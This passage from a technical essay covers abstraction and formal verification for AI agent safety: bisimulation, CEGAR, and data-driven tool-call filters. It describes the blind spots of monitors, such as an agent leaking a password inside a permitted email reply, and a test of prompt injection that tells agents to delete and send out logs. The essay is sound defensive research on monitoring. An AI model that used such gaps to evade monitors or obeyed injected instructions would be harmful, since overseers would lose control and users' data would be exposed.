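A false alarm leaves the engineers without an answer. To get exact answers, they need an abstraction that merges two states only if they behave alike, a condition known as bisimulation. For two states to be related, the harm must be present in both or in neither. If an action can lead from one of them to a state t, the same action must be able to lead from the other to a state related to t. Green and yellow fail this test because only yellow can change directly to red.

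Forward simulation requires this matching in one direction, but bisimulation requires it in both. Ranzato and Tapparo note in *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation* that, with bisimulation, checking the reduced model loses no precision for several widely used logics. Engineers can ask whether the harm is possible and whether the agent can still finish without it.

### Planned actions must be possible

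A plan for avoiding harm depends on having a safe action available. In *Zero-shot Transferable and Persistently Feasible Safe Control for High Dimensional Systems*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2023) consider a robot arm that holds a drill near a person. Their first abstraction keeps only the distance between the drill and the person and its rate of change. But two arm postures can share the same values for both, while only one lets the arm accelerate the drill horizontally. A controller that relies on that acceleration would fail in the other posture.

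Let z be an abstract state, V(z) the abstract actions the controller may use there, and U(x) the ones that the arm can carry out in concrete state x. Wei and colleagues require

V(z) ⊆ U(x) for every x with α(x) = z.

If the postures that map to the same z differ too much, they may share almost no actions. Wei and colleagues therefore add one number to the abstract state: how much acceleration the arm can produce in any direction. The controller can then rely on more acceleration in the postures that allow it. Their arm's full state has 14 variables. In 500 trials on five systems, their controller had no safety violations.

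For the folder, a sensible plan is to copy f2 to the agent's own disk whenever the shared store is short of space. The copy needs 4 GB free on the agent's disk. If α maps a state with 10 GB free on that disk and a state with 1 GB free to the same abstract state, the plan looks safe in both, but with 1 GB free the agent has no safe way to copy f2. The abstract state must also record whether the agent's disk has at least 4 GB free.

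*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) sets a similar condition for planning. If a sound high-level description implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves some result, at least one detailed way of carrying out the sequence must be possible and achieve the same result. All the detailed ways then have the same effects on the high-level facts, but they can still differ in other respects, as P and Q do. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses the same condition for abstractions that language models help to build, so it wouldn't reveal such a difference either.

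### Partition refinement on the folder

Engineers don't have to guess which states behave alike. Partition refinement starts with a few large groups of states and splits a group only when its members behave differently. *A linear parallel algorithm to compute bisimulation and relational coarsest partitions* (2021) describes a basic version, which with named actions works as follows:

1. Separate the states that the specification already distinguishes, such as those before and after a loss.
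2. Choose a group and an action, and find every state from which that action can lead into the group.
3. Split any other group that contains both states that can get there and states that can't. Do the same to the chosen group if necessary.
4. Repeat until no choice of group and action causes a split.

If there are finitely many states, the process must stop, because there cannot be more groups than states. The final groups form a bisimulation, and they are as large as possible because the method separates two states only when they differ in the specification's terms or in the groups they can reach.

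With n states and m transitions, the basic method takes time proportional to m × n in the worst case. Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan reduced this to m log n. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) investigates whether refinement can be faster, and notes that a different technique takes linear time when the system is deterministic and has a single action.

To apply the method to the folder, suppose that both files still need copying, the agent may copy them to the shared store in either order, and nobody else is using the store. Deleting the originals from the folder doesn't affect the store, so the model can omit those actions.

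A state records which files still need copying, how much space is free and whether the other team has lost data. A loss is permanent, so all states after a loss can share a single group, "lost". The remaining states start in four groups, according to whether the agent still has to copy both files, only f1, only f2 or neither.

The first chosen group is "lost". If only f2 remains, copying it causes a loss when less than 4 GB are free, so that group splits at 4 GB. If only f1 remains, the group splits at 3 GB. If both remain, copying f1 causes a loss below 3 GB and copying f2 causes one below 4 GB, so the group splits at both values.

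Next, take the group "only f2 remains, with under 4 GB free". Copying the 3 GB file f1 leads there from any state in which both files remain and 3 to under 7 GB are free. This splits the states with at least 4 GB free at 7 GB. The group "only f1 remains, with under 3 GB free" gives the same boundary, because f2 takes 4 GB and 3 + 4 = 7. Nothing else causes a split, so the states in which both files remain end up in four classes:

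| Free space in the store | Copy f1 only | Copy f2 only | Copy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7 GB | no loss | no loss | no loss |
| 4 to under 7 GB | no loss | no loss | loss |
| 3 to under 4 GB | no loss | loss | loss |
| Under 3 GB | loss | loss | loss |

The store in the example has 5 GB free, which puts it in the class from 4 to under 7 GB. The agent can safely copy either file, but not both.

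Each boundary is necessary. Without the 7 GB boundary, α would merge 8 GB with 5 GB, although copying both files is safe only with 8 GB. Without the 4 GB boundary, it would merge 5 GB with 3.5 GB, which differ in whether f2 fits. Without the 3 GB boundary, it would merge 3.5 GB with 2 GB, which differ in whether f1 fits.

α doesn't need to distinguish amounts of free space any more finely. Copying both files destroys 3 GB of data with 4 GB free, and only 0.1 GB with 6.9 GB free. The stated harm is that the team loses data, regardless of how much, so α can map 4 GB and 6.9 GB of free space to the same value. If the store measures free space in whole megabytes, with 1,000 to the gigabyte, α reduces 10,001 possible values to four.

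The boundary at 4 GB is there because the agent may copy f2 first. Q always starts with f1, so the boundaries at 3 and 7 GB would be enough for Q alone. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent can safely copy both files needs only the boundary at 7 GB.

### Adding detail after a false alarm

Partition refinement can therefore keep more detail than a particular question needs. An alternative is to start with a coarse abstraction and add detail only after a false alarm. This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated for model checking. It repeats three steps:

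1. The model checker looks for an abstract run that violates the specification. If there is none, the system is safe and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, the tool replays that run on the concrete model. If the run is possible there, the tool reports a real violation.
3. If the replay gets stuck, the tool splits the abstract state where this happened, so that the same false alarm can't occur again.

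The replay gets stuck when the abstract state merges two kinds of concrete state: those that the run can reach but that don't allow the next step, and those that allow the next step but that the run can't reach. The split has to separate these two kinds, and any remaining states can go on either side. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest suitable split is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their tool uses a split that separates the two kinds but may not be the coarsest.

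Suppose the agent plans to copy only f2 and 5 GB are free. The first abstraction ignores free space, so the model checker can't rule out a loss and raises an alarm. In the replay, the 4 GB file fits, so the alarm is false. The tool splits the state at 4 GB of free space, and the next check finds no possible loss, so two classes are enough for this plan. If the agent plans to copy both files, the replay confirms the alarm, because the second copy needs 2 GB more than the store has free.

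The method can handle large designs. Clarke and colleagues tested it on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements), which two versions of an existing model checker had failed to verify. Their tool abstracted 144 variables, needed only three refinements and helped them find a subtle error.

But CEGAR relies on a concrete model that somebody has to supply. Suppose the engineers write theirs on the belief that a full store rejects new data. Clarke and colleagues derive the abstract steps from the concrete ones, so no abstract run would include a loss, and the first check would report that copying both files is safe. Starting from a more cautious abstraction wouldn't help. If the engineers allowed for a loss after every copy, the model checker would raise an alarm, but replaying it on the concrete model would show no such loss. The tool would treat a correct warning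 as a false alarm and refine the abstraction until the warning disappeared.

Recorded runs can supply counterexamples that don't depend on such a model. *AutoSpec* (2026) uses mistakes on recorded runs to revise the safety rules of language-model agents. Its rules consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about an event and its context. If mistakes remain when the revision ends, they show where a new predicate would help. For example, if the run of Q is marked harmful and the run of P harmless, the engineers need a predicate about something other than the actions' names, perhaps free space. This requires somebody to have noticed and marked the harm.

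### Complete abstractions

Abstract interpretation, a general theory of approximate reasoning about programs, has a more general account of when false alarms arise. Let p be a set of possible states, f(p) the set of states that an action can produce from them, and A(p) the smallest set that contains p and that the abstraction can describe. The abstraction is complete for f when, for every p,

A(f(p)) = A(f(A(p))).

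In other words, rounding the states before the action loses no more information than rounding them afterwards.

Suppose α has the boundaries at 3 and 4 GB but not the one at 7 GB. Both files remain to be copied, and 8 GB are free. If the agent copies f1 before we round, 5 GB are free, which becomes "at least 4 GB", so f2 fits. If we round first, 8 GB becomes "at least 4 GB", and after the agent copies f1 we know only that at least 1 GB is free. Copying f2 then appears to risk a loss, but this is a false alarm. Adding the boundary at 7 GB removes it.

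Ranzato and Tapparo prove that this connection is general. Partition refinement stops exactly when the partition is complete for the operation that finds the predecessors of a set of states and for the operations that correspond to "and" and "not". Giacobazzi, Ranzato and their co-authors also studied abstractions that aren't partitions. For continuous functions, *Complete abstract interpretations made constructive* (1998) shows how to construct the smallest extension that makes an abstraction complete, now called its complete shell. *Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking* adds that a complete shell may not exist when the functions are only monotone.

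A complete shell can be too detailed to be useful. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues warn in *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* that it may restore the entire concrete description, so they ask only for local completeness, which means completeness for the inputs that matter. Suppose a program computes the absolute value of an odd number, and the abstraction describes sets of numbers by intervals. The smallest interval that contains all odd numbers also contains 0, so the analysis concludes that the result might be 0. If the program later divides by the result, the analysis raises a false alarm. If the inputs are only negative odd numbers, the interval ends at −1, and the analysis correctly rules out 0.

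When a step isn't locally complete, engineers can repair it by adding just enough detail to the abstraction, but in general this process may never end. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) prove in *Elusive but Coverable* that, for any abstraction that keeps some information but not all of it, no algorithm can list exactly the programs for which the abstraction is locally complete on a given input. Under mild conditions, no algorithm can list the remaining programs either. However, an algorithm can list enough locally complete programs to include at least one for every function that such programs compute. Engineers might therefore avoid a false alarm by rewriting the program instead of refining the abstraction.

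The limit doesn't affect the folder model, which is finite when free space is measured in whole megabytes, but it does matter for an agent that can write and run any program. Even where completeness is achievable, it only removes false alarms relative to the concrete model. If that model omits the store's deletions, a complete abstraction omits them too.

### Choosing events for AI agents

Refinement starts from a given set of actions, but someone who monitors an AI agent first has to decide which events to record. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) propose treating an agent's run as a log of events. They argue that the choice of event vocabulary is an abstraction, because two agents indistinguishable in that vocabulary satisfy the same properties.

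In Barke and Murali's example, the vocabulary covers only receiving and sending email. An agent reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a reply. The agent satisfies a rule about when to reply, and the leak never appears in the log. Barke and Murali suggest forbidding any action that the specification doesn't explicitly allow. If the agent may only read and answer email, a monitor can flag the leak as outside the agent's permissions.

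This works if the leak is a separate action that the monitor can detect. If the agent puts the password in the text of its reply, the log contains only a permitted "read" and a permitted "send". Forbidding unlisted actions is a good default, but it can't prevent harmful effects of listed actions, such as the store's deletions.

Engineers can start from the stated harm, but a vocabulary that is adequate for investigating the harm may lack the terms a gate needs to prevent it. A record of the store's deletions shows a loss only after it has happened, but a gate must check beforehand whether the file will fit.

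The rule for translating a run into events also needs care. Barke and Murali describe a specification that forbids acquiring a resource twice without releasing it. An agent acquires a resource and lets a sub-agent work on it. The log might record the agent's release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, and only one of these logs satisfies the specification. Choosing whether start(f1) or finish(f1) marks the moment of copying raised the same difficulty.

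*ProbGuard* (2025) describes each state by a list of predicates chosen for the agent's domain, such as whether the stove is on for a household robot. For the folder, three predicates would be enough: whether at least 3 GB, at least 4 GB and at least 7 GB are free. Only four of the eight combinations of answers are possible, because meeting one threshold means meeting every lower one. Some predicates are harder to evaluate, such as "rotten food", which Barke and Murali mention and a fallible model may have to judge.

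### The cost of detail

Each added detail can multiply the number of abstract states. If an agent used 20 independent stores, each with four classes of free space, there would be 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Methods that process many states at once can sometimes handle far more, but Clarke and colleagues describe the performance of these methods as highly unpredictable. Ji and Filieri had to limit the fragmentation of their abstraction, so they merged neighbouring states with similar behaviour.

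The abstraction also needs more detail when the model of the environment is more realistic. The four classes are enough only if nobody else writes to the store. Suppose a third team may add 1 GB files at any time, and the other team's data are still the oldest. Then it matters how many of these files fit in the free space, so every whole gigabyte of free space becomes a boundary. A 10 GB store has less than 10 GB free while it holds any of the other team's data, so there are ten classes instead of four.

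Detail can also reveal secrets, as when the store's exact free space revealed the size of f1. If a log records only the classes, free space falls from "4 to under 7 GB" to "under 3 GB", which is consistent with any file size between 1 and 7 GB. Deriving the abstraction from the harm therefore gives engineers a reason to leave information out.

Whether fewer classes are acceptable depends on who has to deal with the false alarms. A gate with a single boundary at 7 GB would never let the agent destroy the other team's data, but with 5 GB free it would block even the copy of f2, which is safe by itself. That may be acceptable if the agent can use its own disk, but a nuisance if it can write only to the shared store.

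### The model behind the harm

The statement "the other team loses data" also depends on a model. In the folder example, it is defined as the store deleting data that belongs to the other team. If the team has a backup, the deletion may do no lasting harm. If the store damages a file without deleting it, the team suffers a loss that the definition doesn't cover. To correct either mistake, the engineers have to add backups or file contents to the model, and the larger model will still omit some effects.

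Small changes in wording can reverse the result. Suppose the team says it would mind losing more than 2 GB. Copying both files needs 7 GB, so the loss exceeds 2 GB only if less than 5 GB is free. The three boundaries move from 3, 4 and 7 GB to 1, 2 and 5 GB. The 5 GB in the example now falls in the safest class, although Q destroys as much data as before.

Some harms may have no adequate formal definition. Barke and Murali give the example of graphic images, whose meaning depends on culture. An abstraction derived from a poor substitute definition would preserve that definition, and the proof would not show that anything was missing.

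Formal methods alone can't end this regress, because every derivation starts from assumptions it doesn't prove. But the derivation does make the remaining questions easier to answer. Few people could say whether an abstraction function has the right fibres, whereas the other team knows which data it needs to keep, and the store's administrator should know what happens when the store is full. If the administrator isn't sure, the engineers can fill a test store with worthless files and see what it deletes.

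## Testing an abstraction against logged behaviour

Filling a test store with worthless files checks one fact about the environment. Engineers often also have logs of an agent at work, which they can use to check a whole abstraction. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) describe a filter for tool calls with a bound on the probability of irreversible harm that applies whichever language model makes the calls. The bound depends on a good abstraction, so they test it against the logs.

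### Predicates that summarise a transcript

An agent's transcript contains every prompt, tool call and reply so far, and it can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei use an abstraction function α to replace each transcript with one of a finite set of states. Each state records the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has write access. Tool calls come from a finite list that includes HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the task safely. The filter lists the calls that the agent may make in each state, always including HALT.

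The main assumption is that the predicates screen off the rest of the history. For every transcript h with α(h) = s, and every call a,

Pr(next state is s′ | h, a) = Pr(next state is s′ | s, a).

In other words, if you know s and a, reading the rest of the transcript doesn't help you predict the next state. This is the Markov property. Here it restricts only how the environment responds, so the language model may still use the whole transcript to choose its next call.

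Suppose the shared store starts with 5 GB free and nobody else uses it. The predicates record whether each file has a copy in the store and whether the other team has lost data. When the agent copies f2, the other team loses data if the store already has a copy of f1, and otherwise doesn't, so these predicates are enough to predict the result. Without the predicate for f1, the assumption fails, because the effect of copying f2 depends on an earlier event that the state doesn't record.

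Control theorists have a related idea, the information state, which *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) describes as a compressed history that still supports step-by-step planning. Bisimulation also requires grouped states to behave alike, but engineers check it on a model they already have. Baheri and Wei instead have to estimate the probabilities.

The bound also depends on harm being permanent, HALT always working, and the environment responding the same way whichever model makes the call. The last assumption lets one bound cover every model. The probabilities must also stay the same over time, so if the store's administrator changed its settings, the old logs would no longer support the bound.

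### The declared outcomes of each call

For each state s and call a, the engineers declare a set Out(s, a) of states that could come next. The logs then provide an estimate of how likely each one is. Because the estimate could be wrong, the calculation allows for every distribution over Out(s, a) within a distance β of the observed frequencies. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. With n observations and k declared outcomes, where k is at least 2,

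β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ)).

Here R is the number of state–call pairs with more than one declared outcome, and δ is the accepted probability that the logs are misleading. Baheri and Wei fix n in advance and use only the first n observations, because an agent's earlier results influence which calls it makes later. If a pair has fewer than n observations, the calculation allows every distribution over its declared outcomes.

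The next step is to find the worst case. Let V₀(s) be 1 if s is harmful and 0 otherwise. For each further call,

Vⱼ(s) = max Σ p(s′) · Vⱼ₋₁(s′),

where the maximum is over the calls that the filter permits in s and the distributions p that the calculation allows. The value stays at 1 in harmful states and at 0 after HALT. For a task of at most T calls, the bound is V_T at the starting state. Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no model behind the filter causes harm with a probability above this bound.

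They build the filter by permitting everything, then forbidding one call in one state at a time until the bound is within a chosen budget. This always succeeds, because a filter that permits only HALT has a bound of 0, though such a filter would be useless. The calculation has to cover the whole task. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that some older filters, which judge each step separately, don't guarantee any limit on the total risk.

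Suppose the engineers declare two outcomes for copying a file to the store, one with a loss and one without, and the logs contain 4,000 copies without a loss. With R = 96 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064. Moving a probability x from one outcome to the other changes the distance by 2x, so the chance of loss could be as high as 3.2% for each copy. If the agent may make ten copies, the upper bound on the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or about 0.28. To bring this bound below a budget of 0.05, the engineers would need about 158,000 copies without a loss. With fewer, the filter has to forbid some of the ten copies.

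Now suppose the engineers don't know that the store deletes old data, so they declare only the outcome without a loss. Then there is nothing to estimate, the bound is 0, and the filter permits every copy. Baheri and Wei state that declaring too many outcomes is always safe, but that omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee.

A cautious engineer could declare every state a possible outcome of every call. This roughly doubled β on a small test grid, and it still covers only outcomes that the predicates can express. *ProbGuard*, which also learns probabilities from logs, has a similar weakness. Its users declare which transitions between states are possible, and it gives all the others a probability of zero.

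### The file-system test

Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system. The predicates recorded whether the agent was in a protected directory, had write access, had confirmation for its task and had already made a destructive call. The task was to make a change in the protected directory after obtaining confirmation. There were two routes to harm:

- The agent gives itself write access to the protected directory before it has confirmation, then writes or deletes something there.
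- The agent deletes something elsewhere, then sends a message.

The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took either route. A simpler filter treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it gave the unseen harms a probability of zero. It certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent behind it caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter used the same logs and also certified zero risk, but it did so by forbidding about 4 of the 96 state–call pairs, and the adversary never caused harm. It blocked the unseen calls because the declared outcomes allowed them to lead to harm.

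They then used the same filter, without rebuilding it, on seven controllers: the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each model run at two temperatures (settings for how random its output is). In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes (1,050 in total), the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. When a model proposed a forbidden call, the software blocked it and asked again. After blocking four calls in a row, it ended the episode.

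Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. The paper gives detailed results for five of the seven:

| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5B model, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
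| 3B model, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B model, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7B model, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

At temperature 0, the 7B model was unsafe only when attacked, and 31 of the 39 attacks succeeded. The filter stopped them all by blocking the deletions. The 3B model completed more tasks with the filter than without it, because it tended to give itself write access too early and went back for confirmation when the filter blocked it.

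Each controller had no unsafe episodes in 150, so its true rate of unsafe episodes is below about 2% at 95% confidence. The average rate over all seven is below 0.29%. But Baheri and Wei built the file system themselves and defined harm in terms of their own predicates, so the test couldn't reveal a harm that the predicates omit. The language models were also small, and a more capable one might find an outcome that nobody declared.

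Baheri and Wei could check the bound itself on the test grid because they knew the true probabilities there. They built 100 filters, each from a separate set of 12,000 logged episodes. The true worst-case risk never exceeded the bound. The risk averaged 0.008, and the bound averaged 0.074.

### Deleting a predicate on purpose

Baheri and Wei test whether the predicates capture all the history that affects the next state. They take all the logged occasions when the agent made a particular call in a particular state, and group them by the preceding state. If the assumption holds, the next state should follow the same distribution in every group. They use a statistical test to reject the assumption for that state-call pair if the groups differ by more than chance would explain. Because they test many pairs, they apply a correction that keeps the expected share of false rejections at 5%.

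They also measure the largest distance between any two groups. Even if the history made no difference, this distance would be above zero by chance, so they shuffle the group labels many times to see how large it usually gets.

With all the predicates in place, the file system had 15 pairs with enough data to test, and the test rejected none of them. Baheri and Wei then deleted the confirmation predicate, so each remaining state merged situations in which the agent had confirmation with situations in which it didn't. Seven pairs then had enough data, and the test rejected four of them.

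They repeated both tests with the previous call added to the previous state when forming the groups:

| Predicates | Groups based on | Pairs tested | Pairs rejected | Largest distance | Level that shuffled data exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | previous state | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| All | previous state and call | 16 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Confirmation deleted | previous state | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
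| Confirmation deleted | previous state and call | 7 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Finer groups showed a larger difference after the deletion (0.63 instead of 0.18), but the test rejected fewer pairs because each group had less data. On the grid, the finer groups left no pair with enough data to test.

### The penalty for leftover dependence

Few real abstractions will satisfy the assumption exactly. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) gives general bounds on how much performance a controller can lose when its summary of the history is only approximately sufficient. Baheri and Wei derive a simple version of these bounds for their filter.

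Let η be the largest distance between the next-state distributions for any two possible transcripts that share a state, when the agent makes the same call. A distance of η corresponds to moving a probability of η/2 from some outcomes to others, so leftover dependence can add at most η/2 to the risk at each call. Over T calls, it adds at most

Tη/2.

In the file-system test, T was 10 and the budget was 0.05. Even if the bound is 0 before the penalty is added, η can be at most 0.01, because 10η/2 must not exceed 0.05. Deleting the confirmation predicate gave a measured distance of 0.18, which would add 0.9 to the bound and make it almost worthless. The finer groups gave a distance of 0.63, which would add 3.15 and make the bound useless, because a bound above 1 guarantees nothing.

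The complete set of predicates has a similar problem. Its measured distance of 0.08 would add 0.4, eight times the budget. That distance may be entirely due to chance, since shuffled data often produce larger ones. But if chance alone can produce a distance of 0.20, the test can't distinguish an η of 0.01 from an η of 0.03. This random variation is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so reducing it from 0.20 to 0.01 would take roughly 400 times as many logs.

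The penalty Tη/2 is the maximum increase in the bound, and engineers may find a smaller one by repeating the worst-case calculation with β + η in place of β. If no sequence of permitted calls and declared outcomes leads to harm, the bound stays at 0 for every η, because the larger sets still contain only distributions over declared outcomes. The guarantee then depends entirely on whether the engineers declared every outcome.

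### Why the test can't certify a set of predicates

The penalty needs the largest distance over all possible transcripts, but the test measures the largest distance between groups in the logs. These can be very different. Suppose the only predicate for the folder is whether the other team has lost data, and the store again starts with 5 GB free. The logs contain many copies of two runs:

- copy f1 to the store, list the files, copy f2 to the store
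- list the files, copy f2 to the store

The final copy always causes a loss in the first run and never in the second, so η is 2, the largest possible value. But just before that copy, both runs have the same state ("no loss"), the same previous state ("no loss") and the same previous call ("list the files"). The test therefore puts both runs in the same group under either grouping, which leaves nothing to compare.

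The test also covers only pairs that appear often enough in the logs. This matters less for calls the agent rarely made, because the calculation already allows every distribution over their declared outcomes. It matters more when a call is common but nearly always follows the same state, because the pair may then have enough data to give a small β but too little variety for the test.

If a test rejects an abstraction, that is good evidence that the predicates omit something relevant. A pass means only that the test found no dependence of the kind it looked for, so the choice of test matters. In simulations for *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), the next state depended on the previous two states, which violates the Markov property. A test that compared how long runs took to succeed missed this in all 15 sets of simulated runs, while one that compared models with shorter and longer memories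 detected it in all 15.

Engineers who see a rejection will probably add a predicate and test again. Baheri and Wei prove that engineers can use the same logs to choose the filter and to certify it, but their proof doesn't cover choosing the predicates. Baheri and Wei recommend keeping separate logs for the final bound.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) used 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent in a simulated environment to build a monitor that predicts violations. A test clearly rejected the Markov property for their five risk levels, but they kept the model because a version that also used the previous risk level performed no better. Both versions detected 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. Keeping the model is reasonable for an early-warning system, whose accuracy they can measure on other runs, but would not be for Baheri and Wei's bound, which has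 to hold for models that nobody has tested.

The rejection also means something different in *SafetyDrift*, where a single set of probabilities covers both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The test may have failed only because the agent remembers its earlier actions, and Baheri and Wei's assumption allows such memory.

### When a model's proposals depend on its history

Baheri and Wei's bound allows the model to propose any call in any state. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, consider software that relies on knowing which calls a model may propose. They ask what happens if the software's description of the model omits the history behind each proposal.

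Their smallest example is easy to adapt to the folder. Suppose either the agent's own disk or the shared store is full, and writing to the full one destroys data. The agent has read a message saying which one is full, and it proposes only small, temporary copies to the other. The software between the model and the tools must carry out every proposal. If the description includes both the message and which one is actually full, we can certify every case in which the message is correct.

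If we remove the message from the description, then when the store is full, the description no longer distinguishes agents that read a correct message from agents that read a wrong one, so it has to allow proposals to write to either place. Writing to one of them destroys data, so we can't certify this case. The same is true when the disk is full, which leaves no case we can certify. The description still includes every proposal the model could make and has lost only the connection between the proposal and the history.

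Zhong and Zhu prove that a description without the history never certifies more than one with it, and sometimes certifies nothing when the other certifies a great deal. They also give the condition under which omitting the history loses nothing: for each state in the certified region and each possible proposal, there must be a single response that is safe whichever history led to that proposal. In the example, the problem would disappear if the software could see which place was full and refuse to write there, and Baheri and Wei's filter can always refuse.

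Seeing the proposal can also make certification possible. Suppose the software can choose where to write but can't see whether the disk or the store is full, and we know the agent's message was correct. Before the model proposes anything, neither choice is safe in both cases. If the model proposes the disk, the software can infer that the store is full and write to the disk. Zhong and Zhu prove that seeing the proposal never makes it harder to find a safe response. Seeing it makes a safe response possible when the proposal separates cases that need different responses. If the model might propose either place in both cases, seeing the proposal doesn't help.

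Both uses of history require an assumption about what the model will propose, which Moon and Varshney avoided by letting the model do anything. Zhong and Zhu's experiments give some idea of how reliable this assumption is. Models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families proposed updates for the software to carry out on one of two servers, only one of which was correct at any time. The models kept to the assumed set of proposals in 428 of 450 episodes. With full information, the software completed all 428 without a violation. When it couldn't see which server was correct, it completed none, because Zhong and Zhu had programmed it to wait instead of guessing. They note that the experiments don't directly test the result about discarding history.

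In the other 22 episodes, about one in 20, a model made a proposal outside the assumed set, so the guarantee didn't apply. An engineer who uses a model's history to certify more of its behaviour also has to account for cases like these.
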